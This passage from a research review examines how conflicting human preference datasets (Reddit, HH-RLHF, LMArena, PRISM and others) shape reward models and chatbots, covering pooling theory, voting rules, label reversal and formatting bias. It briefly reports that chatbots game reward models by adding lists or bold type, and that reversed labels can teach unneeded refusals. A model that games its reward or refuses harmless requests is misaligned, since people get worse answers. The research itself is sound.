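Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the responses separately by comparing three sets of responses to the opening prompts from PRISM. The first set contained PRISM's original responses from 21 chatbots, and the second contained independent samples from a single Llama model. For the third, they asked the same model to write several responses together that represented diverse values. A GPT-4o judge labelled all three sets by picking the response that leaned more towards a chosen value, such as tradition. Its accuracy on pairs that people had labelled was 86% for tradition against secular values and 78% for self-expression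 against security.

The researchers fine-tuned chatbots on each set and checked whether they had learned the chosen value. Chatbots fine-tuned on either set of independent responses beat their original versions only about half the time, which suggests they had learned almost nothing. Those fine-tuned on the third set won about 70% to 90% of the time. The prompts and the judge were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the responses.

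This is good evidence that the way researchers sample responses can hide a preference. It doesn't show that sampling can reverse one, because the judge, unlike people, had a fixed goal. If a sampling method puts a feature only in responses that are bad for other reasons, people may reject those responses and appear to dislike the feature.

### Sustainability as a value or a distraction

This may be what happened with sustainability in Community Alignment. Responses that emphasise it win about 33% of the time against responses of the same length that don't, a change in win rate of −34 points. Because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, Movva and colleagues doubted that indifference to the environment explained this, so they read some of the pairs.

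In one comparison, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning response suggested a classic black tuxedo, and the losing one recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. In another, a beginner wanted help building a website, and the losing response told them to think first about the environmental impact of their online presence and to find a web host that used renewable energy. Even an environmentalist might well have voted against both losing responses. Movva and colleagues conclude that the responses about sustainability lost because it wasn't relevant to these prompts.

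The prompt for diverse values probably encouraged such responses, since one way to vary answers to a question about clothes is to focus one on the environment.

A made-up example shows how relevance could create a conflict between datasets. Suppose that when sustainability is relevant to the question, the response that mentions it wins 60% of the time, an effect of +20 points. When it isn't relevant, that response wins 30% of the time, an effect of −40. If sustainability is relevant to 10% of the prompts, the overall effect is

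$$0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times (-40) = -34$$

If another dataset contained mostly questions about home energy use, and sustainability were relevant to 80% of its prompts, the same annotators would produce an effect of +8, so the two datasets would conflict even though the annotators' values were the same.

Relevance is probably only part of the explanation. The effect of sustainability varies with annotators' politics, which would be odd if they were judging only whether the response answered the question. Perhaps annotators tolerate an irrelevant remark more readily when they agree with it. The 75% figure is also weak evidence about values, since it combines centrists with the left, and centrists may not care much about the environment.

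Researchers could test this by labelling whether sustainability is relevant to each prompt, then estimating its effect on annotators' choices separately for relevant and irrelevant prompts. If annotators still preferred responses with less emphasis on sustainability when the question was about cutting energy use, they would probably dislike the advice itself. The same test would be worth running on the critical stance that Reddit voters prefer and Community Alignment's annotators don't.

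### Instructions and whose question it is

The setting could also matter. Li and colleagues suspect that people who know they are giving their opinion to researchers pick what looks respectable. They give the example of an annotator who chooses a nature documentary over *Love Island* but might enjoy *Love Island* more. This would fit the finding that volunteers on Reddit and LMArena like informality, while recruited annotators in PRISM and HH-RLHF don't.

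MultiPref doesn't fit, however. Its annotators were recruited too, yet they tended to choose the more casual and the funnier response.

LMArena's voters like informality and jokes even though they ask their own questions. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that people are less patient with jokes when the question is their own.

| Dataset | Who chooses | Whose question | Informal or casual tone |
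|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Volunteers | Someone else's | Preferred |
| LMArena | Volunteers | Their own | Preferred |
| MultiPref | Recruited annotators | Someone else's | Preferred |
| PRISM | Recruited annotators | Their own | Dispreferred |
| HH-RLHF | Recruited annotators | Their own | Dispreferred |

Only recruited annotators judging answers to their own questions disfavour an informal tone, so the two columns explain the results together but not separately. But the five datasets differ in so many ways that it's easy to find some combination that fits. An informal tone may simply have been a poor fit for PRISM's controversial topics and HH-RLHF's harmful requests.

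The effect of instructions is just as hard to isolate, because datasets with different instructions, such as HH-RLHF and Reddit, also differ in almost everything else. To measure it, researchers would have to give similar people the same pairs of responses and ask some to choose the more helpful response and others to choose the one they enjoyed more.

### Swapping annotators between datasets

The sampling of responses is the best-supported cause, because Zhang and colleagues changed it while holding the prompts and the judge constant. MultiPref makes it unlikely that expertise reverses any common preference about style. Relevance is a convincing explanation for much of the sustainability result, though it rests on reading examples rather than on a controlled test. Reddit and HH-RLHF differ in their people, prompts, responses and instructions, so we can't tell which of these caused their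 conflict over jokes.

A crossed design could separate them. In such a study, the same group of annotators relabels pairs from several datasets, and ideally several groups do this. For jokes, the existing data fill only two of the four cells:

| | Pairs from Reddit | Pairs from HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Forum voters | Jokes preferred | Unknown |
| Crowdworkers | Unknown | Jokes dispreferred |

If crowdworkers chose the jokes in the Reddit pairs and forum voters rejected those in the HH-RLHF pairs, the cause of the disagreement would be the prompts and responses, perhaps the quality of the jokes. If crowdworkers rejected the jokes in both datasets and forum voters chose them in both, the cause would be the annotators or their instructions. Giving both groups the same instructions would distinguish between these two causes. The results could also be mixed. For instance, both groups could like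 Reddit's jokes better, but forum voters could like all the jokes more than crowdworkers did.

The study would need many pairs that contain jokes. With 500 such pairs in each cell, the margin of error on the difference between two cells would be about 13 points. That would be enough to detect a large reversal, but not to distinguish a mild liking for jokes from indifference.

Existing data would allow cheaper, partial tests. Splitting MultiPref's results by whether the prompts came from LMArena or HH-RLHF would show how much the prompts matter when the annotators are the same. In Community Alignment, the same people judged answers to the researchers' questions and to their own. Comparing those judgements would help show whether people judge answers to their own questions differently, provided the topics were similar. Relabelling old pairs can't test this so directly, because the new annotators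 never asked the questions and usually don't have the problems that prompted them.

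## What theory says about training on pooled, conflicting preferences

Developers often train one reward model on several preference datasets. If the datasets conflict over jokes, what the model learns about jokes depends on how many pairs each dataset contributes and on whether the model can distinguish between the datasets.

### One weight for two datasets

Suppose a reward model can see only whether a response contains a joke. It gives joking responses a reward of $w$ and all others zero, so by the Bradley-Terry formula it predicts that a joking response beats a serious one with probability $\sigma(w)$. One dataset has $n_1$ such pairs, of which the joking response wins a share $p_1$, and another has $n_2$ pairs with a share $p_2$. The slope of the training loss is

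$$(n_1 + n_2)\,\sigma(w) - (n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2)$$

The loss is lowest where this slope is zero:

$$\sigma(w) = \frac{n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

The model therefore learns the average of the two win rates, weighted by the number of pairs. Say forum voters choose the joking response in 60% of 6,000 pairs and crowdworkers choose it in 35% of 4,000. The joking response wins 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs, so $w$ is zero. Separate models would have learned a weight of 0.41 from the forum voters and −0.62 from the crowdworkers, so the pooled weight fits neither group.

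| Forum pairs | Crowdworker pairs | Pooled win rate | Learned weight on humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 40% | −0.41 |

Only the sizes of the datasets change from row to row; people's taste in jokes stays the same. A dataset's influence depends on how many of its pairs differ in humour. A dataset of 200,000 pairs in which 1% differ in humour therefore has the same influence as one of 10,000 in which 20% do, since each has 2,000 such pairs.

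A developer could easily miss the conflict, because a weight of zero is also what the model would learn if people were indifferent to the feature. The average loss on these pairs is also only slightly higher with the pooled model (0.693) than with two separate models (0.663).

A small weight can still change a chatbot's behaviour a lot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an ideal training run, in which reinforcement learning multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{kr}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Here $r$ is the reward and $k$ is how strongly training favours higher rewards. Forum voters and crowdworkers together preferred the joke only 55% of the time, but if the chatbot originally joked in 10% of its responses, a weight of 0.20 raises that to 23% when $k$ is 5 and to 86% when $k$ is 20.

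### When the prompt gives the dataset away

Real reward models also take the prompt as input, and a Reddit post looks different from a chat with one of Anthropic's models. If prompts identified the dataset perfectly, the model could learn both preferences, with a weight of 0.41 for forum posts and −0.62 for chats. If a certain kind of prompt came from the forum 80% of the time, the joking response would win 55% of those pairs (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35%), and the weight for such prompts would be 0.20. The model would score the joking response higher wherever more than 60% of similar training prompts came from the forum.

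The model's behaviour on a new prompt then depends on which dataset the prompt resembles. Someone who describes their neighbour's noisy rooster at length, as people do on Reddit, might get a joke, while someone who asks about it in one line gets the noise rules. This would be sensible if the datasets conflict because some questions suit jokes better than others, but if they conflict because different people chose the preferred responses, the model is inferring a person's sense of humour from their writing style.

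Movva and colleagues' predictions improved only slightly on average when they let the effect of a response depend on the prompt. A model would need to do this to reward jokes only on forum-like prompts. The improvement was larger on HH-RLHF, perhaps because its prompts partly reveal which of its two tasks the crowdworker was doing.

This is only partial evidence, because Movva and colleagues tested one dataset at a time. Their test couldn't measure whether prompts reveal which dataset a comparison came from, so a small gain within Reddit is little evidence about a mixture of Reddit and HH-RLHF. They also used a simple regression on embeddings. A full reward model can pick up much subtler cues, including cues in the responses, which were written by people in Reddit and by a 2022 language model in HH-RLHF.

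### Hidden context and Borda count

Hidden context is information that affects a preference label but that the reward model never receives, such as who made the choice and why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term for differences between annotators or labelling criteria, and even for passing moods. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative.

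The rooster question could get three responses: a joke, plain advice, or a joke followed by advice. In this example, forum voters make up 55% of annotators and crowdworkers 45%.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum voters (55%) | Joke | Joke with advice | Plain advice |
| Crowdworkers (45%) | Joke with advice | Plain advice | Joke |

The joke beats each of the others 55% of the time, so its average is 55%. The joke with advice beats the joke 45% of the time and plain advice 100% of the time, so its average is 72.5%. Plain advice averages 22.5%. The joke with advice therefore ranks first, although a majority prefers the joke to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this as a known weakness of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

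*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that any objective for training on preferences amounts to a voting rule, whether or not the developers meant to pick one.

The proof uses the same calculation as the pooled weight. At the lowest loss, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the rewards are in the same order as the Borda counts. In this example, the fitted model gives the joke with advice a reward 0.53 higher than the joke's. It therefore predicts that the joke with advice beats the joke 63% of the time, but the actual rate is 45%.

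Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any reward. Halpern and colleagues show that the result also holds when some responses appear more often than others, but the ranking then depends on how often each appears. In the rooster example, the joke comes first unless plain advice makes up more than 10% of the sampled responses, in which case the joke with advice comes first. Researchers could reverse that order by sampling more paraphrases of the plain advice. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss that reduces this sensitivity to near-duplicates.

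Some developers collect several votes on each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. The joke wins both of its contests, so it would come first.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to a mixture of Reddit and HH-RLHF. It assumes that the same mix of people could judge any pair, but Reddit voters never saw the crowdworkers' pairs. A model that could give every response any reward would fit each dataset separately, without averaging their preferences. The datasets interfere only because a real model has to generalise, using what it learned about jokes in one dataset to score jokes in the other.

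### A unanimous preference can lose

When a reward model uses the same features for different groups, the result can be worse than an average of their preferences. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which give each feature one fixed weight. They proved that the Bradley-Terry loss can make such a model rank a response below one that every annotator likes less, whereas Borda count, a voting rule, never ranks responses this way.

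Their proof uses responses with two features, which we can call humour and detail. Suppose forum voters, now 60% of annotators, like humour but care much more about detail, while crowdworkers dislike humour and don't care about detail. Both groups therefore prefer a response with slightly less humour and slightly more detail. But in the proof, humour alone fits nearly all the other votes as well as any set of scores could. The model gives humour a weight of about 0.27 and detail a weight of almost zero, so it gives a lower reward to the response that everyone prefers.

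Ge and colleagues propose a rule based on Copeland scores that avoids this failure, but they present it as theory rather than as a better way to train chatbots. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm for linear models that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than Bradley-Terry does, on both synthetic and real data. Reward models used in practice learn their own features during training, so they have more flexibility to avoid the problem than the linear models in the proof.

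### How much people care

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour responses that omit it, even though this spares the majority only a minor annoyance and may deprive poorer students of their chance to afford college.

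They show that the ranking does match average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Jokes are unlikely to meet this condition. People differ more over a joke than over the noise rules, and someone who dislikes one flippant joke probably dislikes the next. In general, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

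Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad this can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method delivers, in the worst case. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula, with a number $\beta$ for how reliably the user picks the better response. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

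$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1 and 2.53 when $\beta$ is 5. The proof works roughly as follows. Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and 20% of users love a joke (utility 1) but get nothing from the serious responses. The other 80% get nothing from the joke and a little (0.1) from the serious responses. The joke then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the 20% choose it nearly every time, while the 80% choose the serious response less consistently. The joke's average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for a serious response. The humour weight can therefore be zero even when people benefit much more, on average, from one response than from the other.

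Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee than this minimum. If the chatbot can change freely during training, its distortion is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$ and can't exceed the square of the formula above, which is 6.4 when $\beta$ is 5. In practice, developers limit how far the chatbot drifts from its original behaviour, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. The proof of exponential growth requires that annotators compared responses very different from those the chatbot tends to write. Mixtures of old datasets may well meet this condition, since Reddit comments and the output of 2022 models don't look much like a current chatbot's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion gets when the compared responses are similar to the chatbot's own.

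Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the minimum. It doesn't use a reward, and instead looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. This guarantee covers the worst case, so results may not be better on every prompt. Among the three rooster responses, Nash learning would always choose the joke, which 45% of annotators like least.

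### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal, distributional preference learning, has the reward model output a range of possible rewards for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of reward values. A joke that half of annotators love and half hate will win about half its comparisons against both good and bad responses. A single number can't fit that pattern, but a large $s$ can, so the model can learn that opinions differ without knowing who gave which label.

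To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate $r^2$, the share of the variation in rewards that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from hidden context. They tested this on the two halves of HH-RLHF, where the labelling criterion is known:

| Training data | $r^2$, mean and standard deviation | $r^2$, list of values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
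| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected that the pooled data mixed two criteria, but they give quite different values for the same data, so an $r^2$ means little on its own. It also can't distinguish a real conflict from careless labelling.

Developers can be cautious by scoring each response at the first percentile of its range of possible rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A standard reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response for 25% of the jailbreaks. The version with a list of values preferred it for 32% when they used its average reward, but only 13% when they used the first percentile. That version's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, slightly below the standard model's 68%.

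Caution makes more sense for harmful requests than for humour. Suppose a joke has a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while plain advice has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The joke is better on average, but its first percentile is −1.8, compared with −0.7 for the advice. A cautious chatbot that chose responses by their first percentile would avoid jokes simply because people disagree about them.

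### Telling the model whom it serves

A model can avoid averaging conflicting preferences if it is given each person's group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two equally common types of user who prefer different ones. Each type gets a utility of 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other. Any chatbot that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, while one that uses each user's type to choose a response achieves 1.

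Their training method matches the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once, even if the groups overlap and each person makes only one comparison. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but it needs a larger total sample when groups are small. In a test with simulated comparisons and people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

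Brodkey and colleagues assume that the model is given each person's groups both during training and afterwards. With pooled datasets, developers know during training whether a label came from Reddit or HH-RLHF, but they don't know which dataset's preferences a new user shares. They would need to ask users what they want or infer it from their settings and past conversations. Adding a "Reddit" tag to the training data would help only if someone could later decide when to use it.

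### Whether to pool

Pooling works well for preferences that the datasets share. If annotators in both datasets chose direct answers 60% of the time, 10,000 pooled pairs would estimate that rate to within about one percentage point, compared with 1.5 points for 4,000 pairs alone. Independent labelling mistakes also matter less in a larger sample. Pooling can also cover more kinds of request. A model trained only on advice from Reddit would see few harmful requests like those in HH-RLHF.

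A developer who offers everyone the same chatbot may also want a compromise. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, though critics object that this rewards blandness. A developer could instead give more weight to strong feelings, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

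But averaging labels doesn't create a good compromise. In the rooster example, the joke with advice could win only because somebody had included it among the responses. If every pair had set a bare joke against plain advice, the pooled model could have learned only how much to reward the joke. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in a mixture may cancel out or affect the chatbot in unexpected ways. Both can happen in the examples above, depending on whether the prompts reveal which dataset they came from.

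The stronger objection to pooling is that it settles conflicts by accident, since the result for humour depends on which dataset happened to contain more jokes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should draw on the study of voting to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. Instead of simply pooling the data, developers could give both datasets equal weight, which would change the humour weight from 0.20 to −0.10 in the example with 8,000 forum pairs and 2,000 crowdworker pairs. Equal weighting isn't neutral either, since each crowdworker's choice would then count four times as much as a forum voter's.

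## Training experiments with conflicting preference data

A developer can change individual labels instead of reweighting whole datasets. Movva and colleagues tried this on LMArena, where voters tend to choose a response that fulfils an unsafe request over one that refuses it. They used LMArena votes to train a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model gives its highest score to the response that the benchmark's developers consider best.

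The reward model scored 8.9% on the safety part of the benchmark. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model must have learned to prefer unsafe responses. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on safety. Its scores in other areas, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

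The paper reports the gain as "+37%", meaning 37 percentage points. The new score is about five times the old one, but the model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong.

Reversing labels at random has a much weaker effect. Shen, Sharma and Qin (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024) reversed 30% of the labels in each of four datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Like a judge's random errors, these reversals weaken every preference but don't change its direction. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on only one kind of pair, which can reverse the preference itself.

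(The 79% is less impressive than it sounds. It comes from HH-RLHF, and if the best accuracy there was 65%, guessing would have kept 77% of it.)

### Replacing the voters' choice

The main argument for reversing these labels is that a vote for a grotesque story shows what one visitor wanted, while the chatbot trained on that vote will serve everyone. Reversing them also lets a developer keep the rest of the LMArena data, and anyone can read the 1,000 pairs and object to particular ones.

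However, a reversed label records a choice that nobody made, so the developer's own view goes into the data as if it were human feedback. Because WIMHF's descriptions fit only loosely, some of the 1,000 refusals may have been unnecessary, and reversing those labels would teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

Deleting the pairs would be milder, because the model would get no evidence from them instead of opposite evidence. But the model might keep any preference it had already learned elsewhere.

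Reversing votes seems defensible for requests the developer has already decided to refuse, as long as the developer discloses the change. It would be much harder to defend for jokes, because a developer who reversed every vote for a joke would be replacing the voters' sense of humour with their own.

### Chatbots trained on one dataset at a time

Movva and colleagues tested a reward model, so their result doesn't show that a chatbot trained with it would be safer. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, did train chatbots. They started from the same 13-billion-parameter model each time and used DPO on one of 14 preference datasets. These are some of their results, with higher scores being better:

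| Training data | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| Stanford Human Preferences 2 | 500,000 | 90.4 | 45.6 |
| LMArena, 2023 release | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| LMArena, 2024 release | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 |

UltraFeedback is a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than a person, rates the responses.

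HH-RLHF and LMArena conflict over refusals, and the chatbots trained on them differed by 26 to 35 points on safety. This is good evidence that a conflict between datasets can affect a chatbot's behaviour. LMArena had by far the larger effect despite being much smaller. It also improved instruction following by more than six points, which is a reason not to discard it.

Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training a chatbot with a reward model. The safety gap between chatbots trained on HH-RLHF and those trained on the 2023 LMArena data shrank from about 26 points to 13. The training method therefore affects how strongly a chatbot picks up a dataset's preferences.

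### Mixing datasets

Ivison and colleagues then compared reward models trained on UltraFeedback alone with ones trained on a mixture of UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and four other datasets. They tested each reward model in three ways. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, they checked whether it scored known better responses above known worse ones. In the best-of-16 test, a chatbot wrote 16 responses and the reward model picked one. Finally, they used each reward model to train a chatbot with PPO, keeping the starting chatbot and training prompts the same.

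| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | Trained chatbot: maths | Trained chatbot: AlpacaEval 2 | Trained chatbot: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, mixing raised the RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the chatbot trained with that model was slightly worse on average. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, mixing improved the chatbot's results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares its responses with a reference model's, but worsened its maths. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model fitted noisy data from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The 37-point safety gain from reversed labels may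 therefore not carry over to a chatbot.

The mixture was also larger than UltraFeedback alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of more data. The mixture left out LMArena and Reddit, the two datasets whose voters like an informal tone.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a more practical search for a good mixture. The developers started with 96,911 pairs containing other models' responses and 19,444 pairs containing responses from the model in training. They tried adding more sources of prompts and kept the mixture with the best average score on their development tests, while also looking for strong results on particular skills, such as maths and precise instruction following. This search can't detect a conflict over jokes unless one of the tests is sensitive to jokes. The preferences that Movva and colleagues found in the Tulu mixture, against serious responses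 and for fulfilling requests that violate guidelines, may be side effects that the developers weren't looking for.

### Choosing which pairs to keep

More recently, researchers have selected individual pairs rather than whole datasets. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) first trained a Llama model and a Qwen model separately on each of five datasets. They kept all training settings the same and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks. The Tulu dataset gave the best results, raising Llama's average from 50.1 to 54.0 and Qwen's from 56.6 to 59.6.

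A dataset could help with one task and hurt another. Training Llama on pairs of computer programs raised its score on a coding test from 58 to 71, but lowered its score on a science reasoning test from 55 to 45. Qwen also improved at coding, but its score on the same reasoning test did not fall, so the harm depended on the model as well as the data.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture called UltraMix from parts of all five datasets. They report that it is 30% smaller than the Tulu dataset and leads to better results on key benchmarks. So mixing can help when developers choose the pairs carefully, at least on benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

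However, their method of choosing pairs is a problem for anyone interested in taste. They scored every response with an existing reward model, FsfairX, and its scores matched the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs in four of the datasets. They treat many of the other pairs as noise, but the scores can also conflict with the recorded choice because the annotator had unusual taste.

FsfairX has strong formatting biases. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested it on pairs of responses that were identical except for one formatting feature. The version with bold type won 95.5% of the time, and the version with emojis won only 15%. A filter based on FsfairX could therefore wrongly treat an annotator's preference for emojis as an error. FsfairX was also trained on a pooled collection that included HH-RLHF, Reddit and PKU-SafeRLHF, so data filtered with it will reflect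 whatever balance the training produced between those datasets' preferences.

Shen and colleagues propose simpler ways to compare datasets before training: how much accuracy improves with more data, how much it falls when labels are randomly reversed, and how different the paired responses are. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMArena and PKU-SafeRLHF, one at a time. The best dataset depended on the test. PKU-SafeRLHF was best for safety at every sample size, and 10,000 of its pairs did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

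The researchers also tried training only on pairs with clearly different responses. This often helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones. Their measures describe each dataset separately, so none would reveal a conflict between datasets. For example, two datasets could have the same size, noise and variety even if their annotators had opposite tastes in jokes.

### How few pairs can create a preference

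Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to give a reward model a taste for lists or bold type. They removed every response with the chosen format from a version of UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs in which the formatted response always won. The two responses in each added pair were otherwise identical. The table shows how often the formatted version won in a test on 200 such pairs for each format:

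| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold type wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The original data had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is no more than about 100 pairs. So few pairs were enough to turn indifference to lists into a clear preference for them.

These few pairs had a large effect because they were the only ones whose two responses differed in the chosen format. If the original data had contained 5,000 pairs in which lists lost, adding 100 in which lists won would probably have made little difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when datasets conflict, but it suggests that a dataset with a few hundred jokes could determine how a reward model scores humour if the rest of the training data contained almost none.

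After DPO training with these reward models, a chatbot also used more bold type and lists than before. This happened even with the reward model trained on no formatted responses, perhaps because it already scored bold type slightly higher. The effect was stronger when the chatbot kept writing new responses for the reward model to score during training, as it does in PPO. A chatbot can raise its reward quickly by adding lists, because that is easier than improving its answers.

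Deleting formatted responses removed 57% of the pairs and lowered the reward model's score on the safety part of RewardBench from 83.1 to 75.5. It worked better to train the reward model to give separate scores for quality and format, with a penalty if the quality score correlated with the amount of formatting. This brought the win rates for bold type and lists to 50.5% and 53.0% and left the safety score at 82.9. But this method requires measuring the feature in every response. Software can count bold words, but counting jokes takes an LLM judge, which introduces errors.

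### Keeping a mix of styles

Some developers train chatbots in rounds. In each round, the chatbot writes pairs of responses, a model picks the better response in each pair, and the chatbot learns from those picks. A slight preference for formal language can grow with each round. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* by holding the mix of preferred features constant.

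The researchers began with 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs and asked GPT-4o to guess why the preferred response in each pair won. GPT-4o picked one of five options in each of five areas. The options for tone were formal, authoritative, sophisticated, engaging and familiar, and GPT-4o chose "formal" for 39% of the pairs. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict these features from the prompt alone.

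The classifiers tended to overpredict common features. For example, they assigned "depth" to 82% of prompts, compared with 65% in the original data. Kim and colleagues therefore made the smallest changes to the predictions that would bring the overall shares close to the original ones. GPT-4o then turned the features assigned to each prompt into written instructions, which the chatbot followed when writing its responses.

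After four rounds, the mix of features in the chatbot's responses had hardly changed under the new method, but it had drifted under two standard methods that used the same starting model and prompts. The new method also did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2, with an average win rate of 14.6% over three runs, compared with 13.2% for SPA, the better of the two standard methods. Without the adjustment to the predictions, its win rate was only 12.5%. The new method's responses were also shorter, at about 1,200 characters, compared with 1,700 and 2,400 for the standard methods.

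This is promising, but the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people, and humour wasn't one of the 25 features. GPT-4o both assigned the features and measured the drift, so any consistent errors it made would affect both. The classifiers identified the right tone only about half the time.

Preserving the original mix also preserves any accident in how that mix arose. If developers pooled Reddit with HH-RLHF, the method's target would be the proportion of jokes that the pooled data happened to favour. Whether a person got a joke would then depend on the prompt rather than on what that person likes.

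### Adjusting one feature for each person

Movva and colleagues tested a way to adapt preference predictions to individual annotators. Using Community Alignment, they first estimated average preferences from annotators who had made relatively few choices. For each of the more active annotators, they then used between one and 16 of that person's conversations to adjust the estimated preference for prose over lists, leaving every other preference at the average. They then tried to predict the person's remaining choices.

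With little data, the method stays close to the average. If a person's own choices suggest a coefficient $b$ with standard error $s$, the personal estimate is roughly

$$\beta + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(b - \beta)$$

where $\beta$ is the average coefficient (−0.37 for prose) and $\tau$ is the standard deviation between annotators (0.42). Suppose someone's choices suggest that they like prose, with $b = 0.5$. If the standard error is 0.8, the estimate is −0.18, so the model still predicts that they prefer lists. If more conversations reduce the standard error to 0.3, the estimate becomes 0.21.

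With 16 conversations, AUC rose by 1.1%, or about 0.01, which is statistically significant but small. With only a few conversations, the gain was larger if the researchers picked those in which the responses differed most in their use of lists. That makes sense, since most pairs of responses don't differ in this feature.

Movva and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk feature. A chatbot that learns someone likes paragraphs will probably, at worst, give answers that are harder to skim, but one that learns their politics may tell them only what they already believe. People's choices can also differ from what they say they want. Methods that personalise everything at once may predict choices better, but they don't let developers or users decide which preferences the chatbot should follow.

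The restriction excludes some of the preferences that matter most to people. For example, someone who would like a reply about grief to address their faith will still get the average response. Tone and humour seem closer to formatting than to politics, so they would be reasonable features to try next, although jokes can misfire in ways that formatting can't. This would require more choices from each person, since Movva and colleagues found Community Alignment too sparse to fit many features at once.

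### An untested question

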